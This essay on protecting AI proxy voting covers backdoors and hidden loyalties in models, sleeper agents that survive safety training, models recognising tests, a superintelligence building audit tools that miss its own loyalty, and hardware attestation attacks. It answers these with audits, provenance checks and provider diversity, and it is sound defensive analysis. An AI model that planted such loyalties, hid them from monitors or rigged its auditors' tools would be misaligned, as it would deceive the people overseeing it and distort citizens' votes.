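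The backdoor in that study was very simple and only made the model produce gibberish. A loyalty that depends on judging a situation seems to need much more data. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a simple backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed a training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70 percent. The 250-document figure is therefore a reason to worry about narrow backdoors but weak evidence about broad loyalties.

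Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors could survive ordinary safety training, and that training a model against examples of its own bad behaviour could even teach it to hide the backdoor better. An authority should therefore not assume that a few weeks of extra training on faithful votes would remove a backdoor from a suspect proxy. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues later detected the backdoors from the 2024 study with a simple test of the model's internal activity, but it is still unknown whether the test would work on a model trained to evade it.

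### A backdoor that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no practical tool would be good enough for an audit to succeed. In other cases, a failed audit might only mean that the auditors need better tools.

Their theorems concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. One example is a bank's model for approving loans. The company that trains it could secretly sell customers a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval. Let *h* be an honestly trained classifier that answers +1 or −1, and let *h*′ be one with a backdoor. Whoever holds a secret key can change any input *x* very slightly, into *x*′, so that

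*h*′(*x*′) = −*h*′(*x*).

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *D* that a computer can run in a practical amount of time, the difference

| Pr[*D* flags *h*′] − Pr[*D* flags *h*] |

is negligible. Any such test would then accuse honest classifiers almost exactly as often as it accused those with a backdoor.

One theorem shows that a backdoor can be hidden in any classifier if the auditor can only submit inputs and read the answers. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. As long as nobody can forge the signatures, an auditor without the key can't find even one input on which the classifier differs from the original. This kind of backdoor can also survive further training.

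In the other main result, the auditor has the weights and the training data as well, but still can't tell the classifiers apart. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the initial random numbers. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. Most cryptographers believe something like this, but nobody has proved it. A superintelligence might solve the problems and detect such a backdoor, but it might also be the one that planted it.

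Nobody has proved that a large language model can contain a backdoor hidden this well from someone who can read its weights. The theorems also don't rule out tests that catch less carefully designed backdoors, as several of the auditing experiments did. But they do rule out a general guarantee, so an authority can't certify that a proxy contains no backdoor just because it passed every test.

The key holder also has to get the altered input to the proxy. A superintelligence that drafted ballot questions could do this with an odd choice of synonyms or punctuation. Independent writers could restate every motion to remove loaded wording, and this would probably remove the signal too. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a comparable defence, which adds random noise to the input. It works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be.

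The theorems are about finding a backdoor before anyone uses it. Once proxies have voted the wrong way, a pooled audit can still detect the errors without finding what caused them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone could remove a backdoor that no one can detect. It compares this to handwashing, which people do without knowing whether there are germs on their hands.

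They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers to 15 percent of questions, scattered at random. Suppose that it works with the numbers 0 to 999 and then starts again at 0. Someone who wants to know 7 + 5 doesn't ask for it directly. She picks a random number, say 400, and asks for three other sums:

1. 7 + 400, which is 407.
2. 5 − 400, which is −395, or 605 after starting again from the top.
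3. 407 + 605, which is 1,012, or 12.

The 400s cancel, so the answer is right whenever all three steps are right, which happens at least 61 percent of the time. If she repeats this with about a hundred different random numbers and takes the most common answer, she will be right about 99 percent of the time. A wrong answer stored under "7 + 5" does no harm, because she almost never asks that question.

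Goldwasser and colleagues extended the approach to deliberate backdoors in several kinds of prediction task. They assume that the true answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a straight-line relationship or a shallow decision tree, but assume nothing about the suspect model's inner workings. They also show that every method needs some assumption about the task.

A citizen's political views are unlikely to meet that requirement. Nobody knows how to split "Should the superintelligence run the power grid?" into random questions whose answers can be combined to give her vote. The method might still protect simpler parts of the system, such as the software that counts the votes.

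### When the suspect builds the auditors' tools

AI companies already have to judge whether their own models have hidden aims. A model is misaligned when its aims differ from what its developers intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

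METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR says Anthropic removed nothing.

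The main reason for reassurance would not apply to a superintelligence, whose abilities are by definition not limited in that way. Auditors would have only detection methods to rely on, which METR already doubted.

Auditors also increasingly rely on AI to do the work. In AuditBench, Claude models wrote much of the training material, conducted the investigations and judged the results. Anthropic's risk report includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, the model family under assessment. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes it as typical for one leading AI agent to monitor another. Its tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training process could compromise the monitor too.

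The damage this would do to an audit can be put in numbers. Suppose a tool detects a loyalty with probability *d* and accuses an honest proxy with probability *f*. When the tool finds nothing,

odds of a loyalty afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*).

Suppose an authority puts the chance that the proxies have a hidden loyalty at 10 percent, and the tool gives no false positives. If the tool catches 58 percent of hidden loyalties, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.5 percent. If it catches 22 percent, the chance falls only to 8 percent. If the superintelligence built the tool to overlook its own loyalty, the detection rate *d* is zero for that loyalty, so a clean result is no evidence against it.

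An authority could check the tool by planting practice loyalties in copies of the proxies. This is worth doing because it would expose a tool that doesn't work. But the test measures *d* only for loyalties that people know how to plant, and a superintelligence could supply a tool that found all of those and still missed the ones it had planted itself.

A weaker tool from an unrelated builder may therefore be more useful than a stronger one from the suspect. The authority could use models older than the superintelligence, and staff who compare votes with citizens' answers by hand. These auditors would not have to match the superintelligence's abilities, because they would be examining the proxies, which may be fairly small and cheap models. They could still miss a loyalty that the superintelligence had designed to evade them, especially if it had obtained copies of their tools to practise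 on.

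## Provenance requirements: lessons from compilers and voting machines

Audits examine a finished proxy, but an election authority could also demand provenance, meaning checkable evidence of what the proxy was derived from and which version is running. Programmers have faced a similar problem with compilers since the 1970s, and election officials have faced one with voting machines.

### A compiler that hides its own flaw

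Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into an executable, the machine instructions that a computer runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains why reading the source code isn't enough. It was Ken Thompson's lecture on accepting the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, which he received as a co-creator of the Unix operating system.

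Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version builds the next. Thompson described a compiler that someone had altered in two ways. When it translated the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password. When it translated a clean copy of its own source code, it put both alterations back. The attacker could then delete the alterations from the source code, and each new compiler would still contain them.

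Compilers can inherit harmless information in the same way. Thompson once had to specify in a compiler's source code that the number 11 stands for a particular character. He could then remove the number from the source code, because each compiler passed it on to the next. He thought this was as close to a "learning" program as any he had seen.

A superintelligence that trains proxies is in the compiler's position. People could read all the training software and miss a bias that came from the system that wrote the examples or graded the answers.

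### Wheeler's defence

Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not entirely create yourself. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a less drastic answer, which is to check a suspect compiler with a second one. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its published source code and *T* the second compiler.

1. Compile *s* with *A*. The result should be an exact copy of *A*. A dishonest compiler can pass this step, which only confirms that the process is repeatable.
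2. Compile *s* with *T*, and call the result *B*. Its instructions will differ from *A*'s, because compilers translate in different ways, but it should do the same job.
3. Compile *s* with *B*, and call the result *C*.
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

If *s* describes *A* accurately, *A* and *B* are translations of the same program and must produce the same output from the same source code, so *C* will match *A*. If *A* contains a hidden addition, *C* will lack it, because *A* was not used to make *C*.

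The method's two main conditions are that the second compiler is independent of the first and that builds are exactly reproducible. *T* can be slow or even malicious, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. Wheeler prefers a compiler by different authors, ideally one older than *A*, since an attacker is unlikely to have planted a trick aimed at a program that didn't exist yet.

Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), includes a formal proof and tests on four compilers. One was a small compiler with a deliberate flaw, and another was GCC, which is large and widely used.

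A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code. If the source code contains something malicious, so will the executable, but people can look for it by reading the source.

### Which conditions AI training meets

A model's weights correspond to the executable. The training data, software, settings and initial random numbers together correspond to the source code.

Training a large model twice rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the sums. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, so adding 4 twice changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips do many sums at once, in an order that can vary, and the differences build up over a long training run. Engineers can keep the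 order constant, which slows training somewhat, but a different make of chip may still round differently. Wheeler's two conditions therefore conflict here, because independent hardware makes an exact match less likely.

An approximate comparison might be good enough to expose a tilt. Suppose two honest training runs produce proxies that disagree on 2 percent of votes. On 10,000 test ballots about 200 votes would differ, roughly 100 in each direction. If someone had secretly tampered with one run to tilt opponents' proxies just enough to reverse the power grid vote, about 180 more votes would differ, all in the same direction. (The authority should choose the initial random numbers itself, because the undetectable backdoors described earlier can hide there.)

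Independence is harder to achieve. An outside laboratory could write its own training software and repeat the provider's run, which would expose tampering by the provider's staff or software. But if the superintelligence wrote the training examples, a laboratory that reuses them will reproduce any bias they carry, and its proxies will match the provider's perfectly. If another model writes new examples, the proxies will differ, but nobody will know whether tampering is the reason. Two C compilers have to agree because the language's rules define what a program means, but no rules define what a good training example about power grids should contain.

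With compilers, people can at least read the source code after a match. Reading training data is much less helpful, because nobody could have found the love of owls by reading lists of numbers.

Repeating a training run also takes about as much computing as the original. Small adjustments are easy to repeat; the one by Taubenfeld and colleagues took less than ten minutes. Repeating the training of a large base model would take a data centre, so an authority might be tempted to do it only every few years. Wheeler warns against such gaps, because an attacker could put a flaw in one version of a compiler's source code and remove it from the next, while the compiled program kept copying the flaw into later versions. An old bias could persist in the same way if each year's proxies start from the previous year's weights, so the authority would have to check the whole lineage.

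Wheeler expected a few trusted organisations to check files for everyone else and publish the fingerprints of those that passed. They could do this without making the source code public. A provider that wanted to keep its training data secret could accept the same arrangement.

### Signed files and attested hardware

A digital signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced software that can sign AI models of any size and format. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

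A signature protects people only if someone checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual job. Some models take up more than a terabyte, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to check such files at every stage. Someone also has to sign a model again each time an engineer converts it. Providers often run a quantised copy, with the weights rounded to save memory, and the original signature isn't valid for that copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap".

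A valid signature on the right file doesn't show that the host is using that file. Attested hardware is meant to show this. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An authority can check this signed report remotely, and the report can cover the proxy's instructions and settings as well as the model. Some current AI chips offer attestation, usually with little loss of speed.

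The authority has to trust the manufacturer, though, and the provider has the machine in its own building. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys and forged reports using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. A dishonest provider would have the physical access such an attack needs, so the authority should put the machines in buildings the provider doesn't control.

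### Proving which model answered

Cryptography lets people check the model without trusting the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It then creates a proof for each reply, and anyone can check that proof against the commitment without learning the weights.

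The prototype works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving a reply takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing it. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that each request is limited to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The citizen's record, the briefing and the answer would all have to fit within that limit.

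If ten million proxies each answered ten thousand questions of that length a year, the provider would need about 30,000 chips running all year to prove every vote. But FlashProve can create proofs after the votes are cast. The provider could publish fingerprints of all the votes and of what each proxy had read, and the authority could then choose one in every thousand votes for the provider to prove, which would take only about 30 chips. A provider that secretly sent dull questions to a cheaper model would run a high risk of getting caught.

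FlashProve also depends on its own software. Pogorelec reports that the team won't promise that its paper, formal protocol and running code all agree, so someone has to compare them by hand. A proof that the approved model cast a vote would also be just as valid if that model had a hidden loyalty.

Proofs about training are less developed. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answers to a set of authorised training data without revealing the data. It adds less than two seconds, partly because it doesn't verify the individual steps of training. Cryptographic proof of a complete large training run has only been proposed. Even a perfect proof would show only that the provider used the data it declared, not that the data were harmless.

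### Software can have proofs, but weights so far cannot

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone tries, a proof covers every input the specification allows. Formal verification used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

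Claude started with existing tests that try to crash a program by feeding it many unusual inputs. It turned the tests into specifications and proved that the programs would not crash. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees cover 239 entry points and apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

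These proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't depend on trusting the compiler. If the compiler had added something that made a program crash, the proof would have failed, but Thompson's secret password doesn't cause crashes. To rule it out, somebody would have to specify who may log in. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part.

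Much of the software around a proxy could have a useful specification. One specification might require that the model receive only published instructions, which would have covered xAI's accidental return to old instructions in July 2025. Others might require that the host load only approved weights, or that the counted vote be the one the model cast. The superintelligence could write the proofs that the software meets these specifications, because a much simpler program can check each step. People would have to write the specifications and get the checker from a source other than the superintelligence.

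Model weights are harder to verify. Researchers have proved narrow facts about small neural networks, such as that slight changes to certain images won't change how a network labels them. Nobody has specified "votes as this citizen would" in a form that a proof could use, let alone proved it of a large language model. An authority's verified system could therefore faithfully deliver the votes of a captured model.

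### Checking the result instead of the machine

Election experts reached a similar impasse with touch-screen voting machines that kept no paper record. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed avoiding any system in which an unnoticed software fault could undetectably change the result. Rivest (2008), in a paper with the same title, summed up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

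Rivest also points out the limits of the alternatives. Confirming that a machine runs the certified version doesn't show that version is error-free. Testing machines during an election may not catch malicious software, because someone could signal to it when a test is under way.

In the most common software-independent system, voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them. Officials can detect scanner errors by counting the paper. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine randomly drawn ballots until they have strong evidence for the announced result, or else count every ballot by hand. Colorado began using such audits statewide in 2017.

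In one version for a two-way vote, officials start with the number 1. They multiply it by 2*w* for each ballot they draw for the winner and by 2(1 − *w*) for each ballot for the loser, where *w* is the winner's announced share. If the number reaches 20, they confirm the result. In a tied vote the number would stay at 1 on average, so it would reach 20 at most one time in 20. The chance of confirming a wrong result is therefore no more than 5 percent.

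When the announced result is correct, officials need to check about 600 ballots on average to confirm a 55 percent win. They would need to check about 190,000 to confirm the 50.3 percent win that the tilted proxies produced in the power grid vote.

Rivest suggests imagining that an adversary can secretly replace all the software in a voting system. If the adversary could then change the result without risk of detection, the system depends on its software. AI proxy voting fails this test without added safeguards, because the proxy both makes the choice and creates the only record of it.

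### A paper ballot for a proxy

The closest equivalent to the paper ballot is the citizen's own answer to the ballot question, which the authority collects as in a pooled audit and keeps out of the provider's reach. The proxy's record of its citizen's views can't serve as that equivalent, because the proxy helps to write it and the provider may store it. A receipt showing how the proxy voted isn't enough either, because it doesn't show what the citizen wanted.

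If every citizen had to give such an answer, at one minute per question, ten thousand questions a year would take each of them 167 hours, and they might as well vote directly. The authority would instead have to draw citizens by lot for each question. If each citizen drawn needed 15 minutes to read a briefing and answer, confirming a 55 percent win would take about 150 hours in total, and confirming the power grid result would take about 48,000 hours.

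A sample can show that a result is doubtful but can't replace it. Officials can count every paper ballot and correct the error. With proxies there would be no full set of answers to count, so the authority would have to hold the vote again by hand. In the power grid vote, only 48 percent of citizens actually supported the motion, so the audit would almost certainly fail to confirm that it had passed.

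This type of audit protects secrecy fairly well. The citizens in the sample can answer anonymously, because the authority compares only their total with the announced result and never needs to see how any one person's proxy voted. A pooled audit reveals more, including which side's proxies make more errors, but it requires someone to match each citizen's answer with her proxy's vote. Rivest describes cryptographic receipts that let a voter check that the system recorded her vote correctly, without showing anyone how she voted. A citizen could use one to check that her proxy's vote was counted, but not whether the proxy should have cast that vote.

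Unlike ballots in a box, citizens may also refuse to take part in an audit. If supporters of a motion were keener to answer than opponents, the audit could confirm a wrong result. The authority could pay people to answer or make it a duty, like jury service. Rivest's approach needs only enough vigilant voters to make detection likely. Relying on a few hundred conscientious people per question may therefore do more good than asking millions to monitor their proxies.

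The comparison with paper ballots is weakest where citizens have no opinion yet. Rivest notes that software might influence voters subtly, for example by showing one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters. Software independence doesn't cover this, because there is no correct result until voters have chosen. A proxy will answer many questions on which its citizen has never made a choice. When the authority draws her name, she will have to form an opinion from a briefing. Even an independent briefing might not undo years of conversations with a persuasive proxy, so her answer may share the proxy's bias.

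## Diversity requirements: do independently built systems fail independently?

An election authority could also require many providers, so that none of them controls many votes. In the power grid vote, a captured provider with a sixteenth of the market would need about 55 points of extra error among opponents to reverse the result. It would have to get six in ten of those customers' votes wrong, and they would probably notice. (If support stood at 49.9 percent, 2.9 points would be enough, so very close votes would still be at risk.)

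This protection fails if the other fifteen providers are biased in the same direction. Software engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether separately built systems fail independently.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If the programmers make different mistakes, the majority should almost never be wrong.

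In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

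The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed about 7 tests in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round their results. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The programmers probably didn't copy from each other, because the shared faults involved versions from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart.

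With voting, groups of three versions still failed far fewer tests than single versions, about 4 in 100,000 on average, although the figure would have been about 1 in a million if the versions had failed independently. However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

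### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected strongly, as did three former students. They blamed the result on classroom programmers, a casual development process and a small programming problem. In UCLA's own study, six teams had each used a different programming language, and the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

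In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson responded that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study did not test whether failures were independent, and its 64-page specification told the programmers which algorithms to use, which left less room for variety.

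Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a NASA study of 20 versions, which used methods close to UCLA's and had one of their critics on its team. It also found that failures were not independent. That largely settles the question for programs of this kind, but all the experiments used small programs. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and never claimed that N-version programming was useless.

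Cost was long the main obstacle to N-version programming, since several versions cost several times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with the method again. But versions written by the same language model are not independently built.

### Hard questions are hard for everyone

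Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation that doesn't require any contact between programmers. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input *x*. Two separately written programs both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

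(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two independently built systems also failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is that square plus the variance in failure probability across inputs. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so joint failures are otherwise more common than independence predicts.

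Suppose that nine in ten ballot questions are familiar and proxies get them wrong 1 percent of the time, while the tenth concerns something new and they get it wrong 41 percent of the time. The average error rate is 5 percent. If two proxies for the same citizen erred independently across all questions, both would be wrong on 0.25 percent of them. If their errors are independent only within each type of question, both are wrong on about 1.7 percent. Nearly all of those joint errors fall on the new questions, which would include many about the superintelligence.

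Littlewood and Miller extended this model in 1989 to programs written by different methods, A and B. The chance that both fail becomes

(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance can be negative if method A does well where method B does badly, which would make the pair even safer than if the two failed independently. This is the theoretical case for forced diversity, which means requiring teams to use different languages, tools or tests instead of leaving the differences to chance. Littlewood and colleagues report negative covariance only in a rather contrived experiment, and say that nobody could justify assuming it in a real system.

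### Language models make the same mistakes

Companies train language models on much of the same text, so their errors might be even more alike than students'. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

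The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3 percent would get no interviews. When the firms used 20 different models, around 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for any firm, but the example shows that using 20 suppliers instead of one can add little independence.

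*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models, adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It too found that mistakes became more similar as models improved. Mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so question difficulty explains little of that trend.

Work from 2026 gives the same picture:

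| Task | Models | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | Errors correlate at 0.77 on average, against 0.1 to 0.3 for people |
| Estimating quantities | 15 small models | Errors correlate at 0.59, so 30 different models would count as about 1.65 independent ones |
| Colombian law | 15 models | Models that are wrong pick the same wrong answer 87% of the time |
| Competition maths | 67 models from 21 providers | Every model is wrong on 5.2% of problems |

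The forecasting result comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), and the estimates from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). In the legal test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent, but the majority often outvoted the models that were right.

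Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used the correlation between every pair of models to predict how often all 67 would fail together on the maths problems, and got 2.3 percent. The true figure was more than twice that, though it rests on only 17 problems. An authority that checked proxies only in pairs could therefore underestimate the risk that all of them fail at once.

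All these tasks have right answers, or at least outcomes that people can check later, whereas a proxy's task is to vote as its citizen would. Nobody has measured how strongly rival proxies' errors would correlate. The closest evidence is the Japanese election study, in which rival chatbots favoured the same party.

### Models as judges of other models

Similar models are also poor judges of each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 percent correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51 percent to 41.

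Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models favoured their own answers.

An authority that used one company's model to audit another company's proxies might approve errors that both make. If that model had to decide whether a proxy or its citizen had interpreted a ballot question better, it might side with the proxy. A pooled audit should rely on the citizens' own answers, with people settling any disputes about what the citizens meant.

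### What more providers buy

Suppose there are *k* providers of equal size. Provider *i* has a tilt *T*ᵢ, measured as the extra percentage points of error it adds among a motion's opponents. (A negative tilt means fewer errors than usual.) Each tilt averages zero over many questions, with a standard deviation of τ, and any two providers' tilts have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is

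(1/*k*²) [*k*τ² + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*τ²] = τ² [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*].

The first term in the left-hand brackets comes from each provider's own variation and the second from the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs. The average tilt therefore has a spread of

τ √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*).

The table gives this spread in points when τ is 4.

| Providers | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
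| 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

When providers' tilts are uncorrelated, sixteen providers reduce the spread to a quarter of what it would be with one. At a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it only to just under three quarters, and no number of providers could bring it below τ√*r*, or 2.8 points.

Reversing the power grid vote takes an average tilt of about 3.5 points. If tilts follow a bell curve, a monopolist would reverse the vote by accident about 19 percent of the time. Sixteen providers with independent tilts would do so about once in 3,700 votes, but if their tilts had a correlation of 0.5, they would do so 12 percent of the time.

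Personal records would make individual proxies' errors less alike, but might do less to lower *r*, because a provider's tilt is what remains after the differences between its customers average out. The formula also leaves out any constant tilt that all providers share. If every provider always favoured centralised projects by 3 points, the average tilt would be 3 points however many providers there were.

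### Different brands, related models

Rival companies' models may be related because one company has distilled another's. Distillation is a standard technique, but American officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale.

Whether the companies had permission matters more to the Americans than to an election authority. If the accusation is right, a Chinese proxy and an American one could have a common ancestor that neither provider mentions. Training on number lists seldom passes hidden preferences between unrelated base models, but training on ordinary answers can pass on habits. A provider that trained its proxies on a captured rival's answers might copy the rival's bias without knowing it.

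Distillation also complicates the research on similar errors. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from distorting the result. That works if companies distil their own models, but not if they distil each other's.

Companies building voting proxies would be most tempted to train them on examples written by the superintelligence. If sixteen companies each decided to do this, for good commercial reasons, their proxies would still have separate brands and weights but might all lean towards the superintelligence's view of a good plan.

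### Rules an authority could adopt

A cap on market share is the easiest rule to enforce, because an authority can count each provider's customers. It also stops one large provider from undoing the benefit of many small ones. When shares are unequal, the sum of their squares replaces 1/*k* in the formula. If one company has half the market and ten others have 5 percent each, the sum is 0.275, so the eleven companies protect citizens only about as well as 3.6 equal ones. But a cap doesn't reduce the correlation between providers' failures, because sixteen companies could meet it by offering the same free base model under their own names.

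An authority could therefore apply the cap to lineages instead of brands, so that no family of related models casts more than a sixteenth of the votes. The authority would need the provenance evidence described earlier, and distillation would be hard to prove, since a student model doesn't contain a copy of its teacher's weights. *The Universe of Universes* (2026) proposes scoring each pair of models by how much training data they share and choosing combinations with little overlap. That would help only if companies disclosed their data honestly.

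Separate lineages may also lower *r* less than hoped. On a mixed set of questions in Chen's study, errors correlated at 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 across families. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Among the small models that estimated quantities, those from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those from different families. The rule makes more sense as a defence against sabotage, because a backdoor in one base model could then reach only a sixteenth of the proxies.

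Alternatively, each proxy could ask several models from different lineages how its citizen would vote and follow the majority. Suppose every proxy uses the same three models, and each errs independently 5 percent of the time. If one supplier were captured, its model would have to be wrong on about 45 percent of opponents' votes to reverse the power grid result, compared with only 8.5 percent for a captured monopolist. An auditor could also see, without asking any citizens, that the captured model disagrees with the other two.

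However, a majority vote can be less accurate than each of the models voting. For example, one model might get difficult questions about energy and defence wrong, another defence and health, and a third health and energy. Each model is right about one subject, but the majority is wrong about all three. Littlewood and colleagues note that varied methods can make a two-out-of-three system worse than a single method would. Chen found that combining models rarely beats the best single one, because no way of choosing among their answers helps when all of them are wrong.

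The proxy could instead stop when its models disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that control wing surfaces on the Airbus A310. If their outputs differ too much, the system disconnects and the crew can still land the plane by backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, a disagreement turned the signals red. A proxy has no equally safe setting, because abstaining can also change a result, so it would have to ask its citizen. Three independent models that are each wrong 5 percent of the time would disagree on about 14 percent of questions. At ten thousand questions a year, the proxy would ask its citizen about four a day, more than most people would answer. Asking only about votes on the superintelligence or its provider would be manageable.

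The authority could also use forced diversity to lower *r* directly, by commissioning models with different political leanings. If two equal providers always leaned in opposite directions by the same amount, their correlation would be −1 and their average tilt zero. Competition hasn't produced this variety by itself, judging by the 66 models that all fell in a narrow region of the Swiss political map.

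Whoever chose the range of leanings would have a lot of power. Models that differ on taxes and immigration could still agree that the superintelligence should have more freedom. Opposite leanings also cancel only if each model serves a cross-section of the public. If citizens chose models that agreed with them, a model would more often fill a gap in a citizen's record with something she might well have said, which seems good for her. But the errors on the two sides would no longer cancel reliably, and the side with the more one-sided model would gain votes.

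The best policy seems to combine two of the rules, capping each lineage and requiring each proxy to use several models on the most important votes. Politically varied models are worth testing in a pilot, but there is too little evidence to require them.

### What diversity costs

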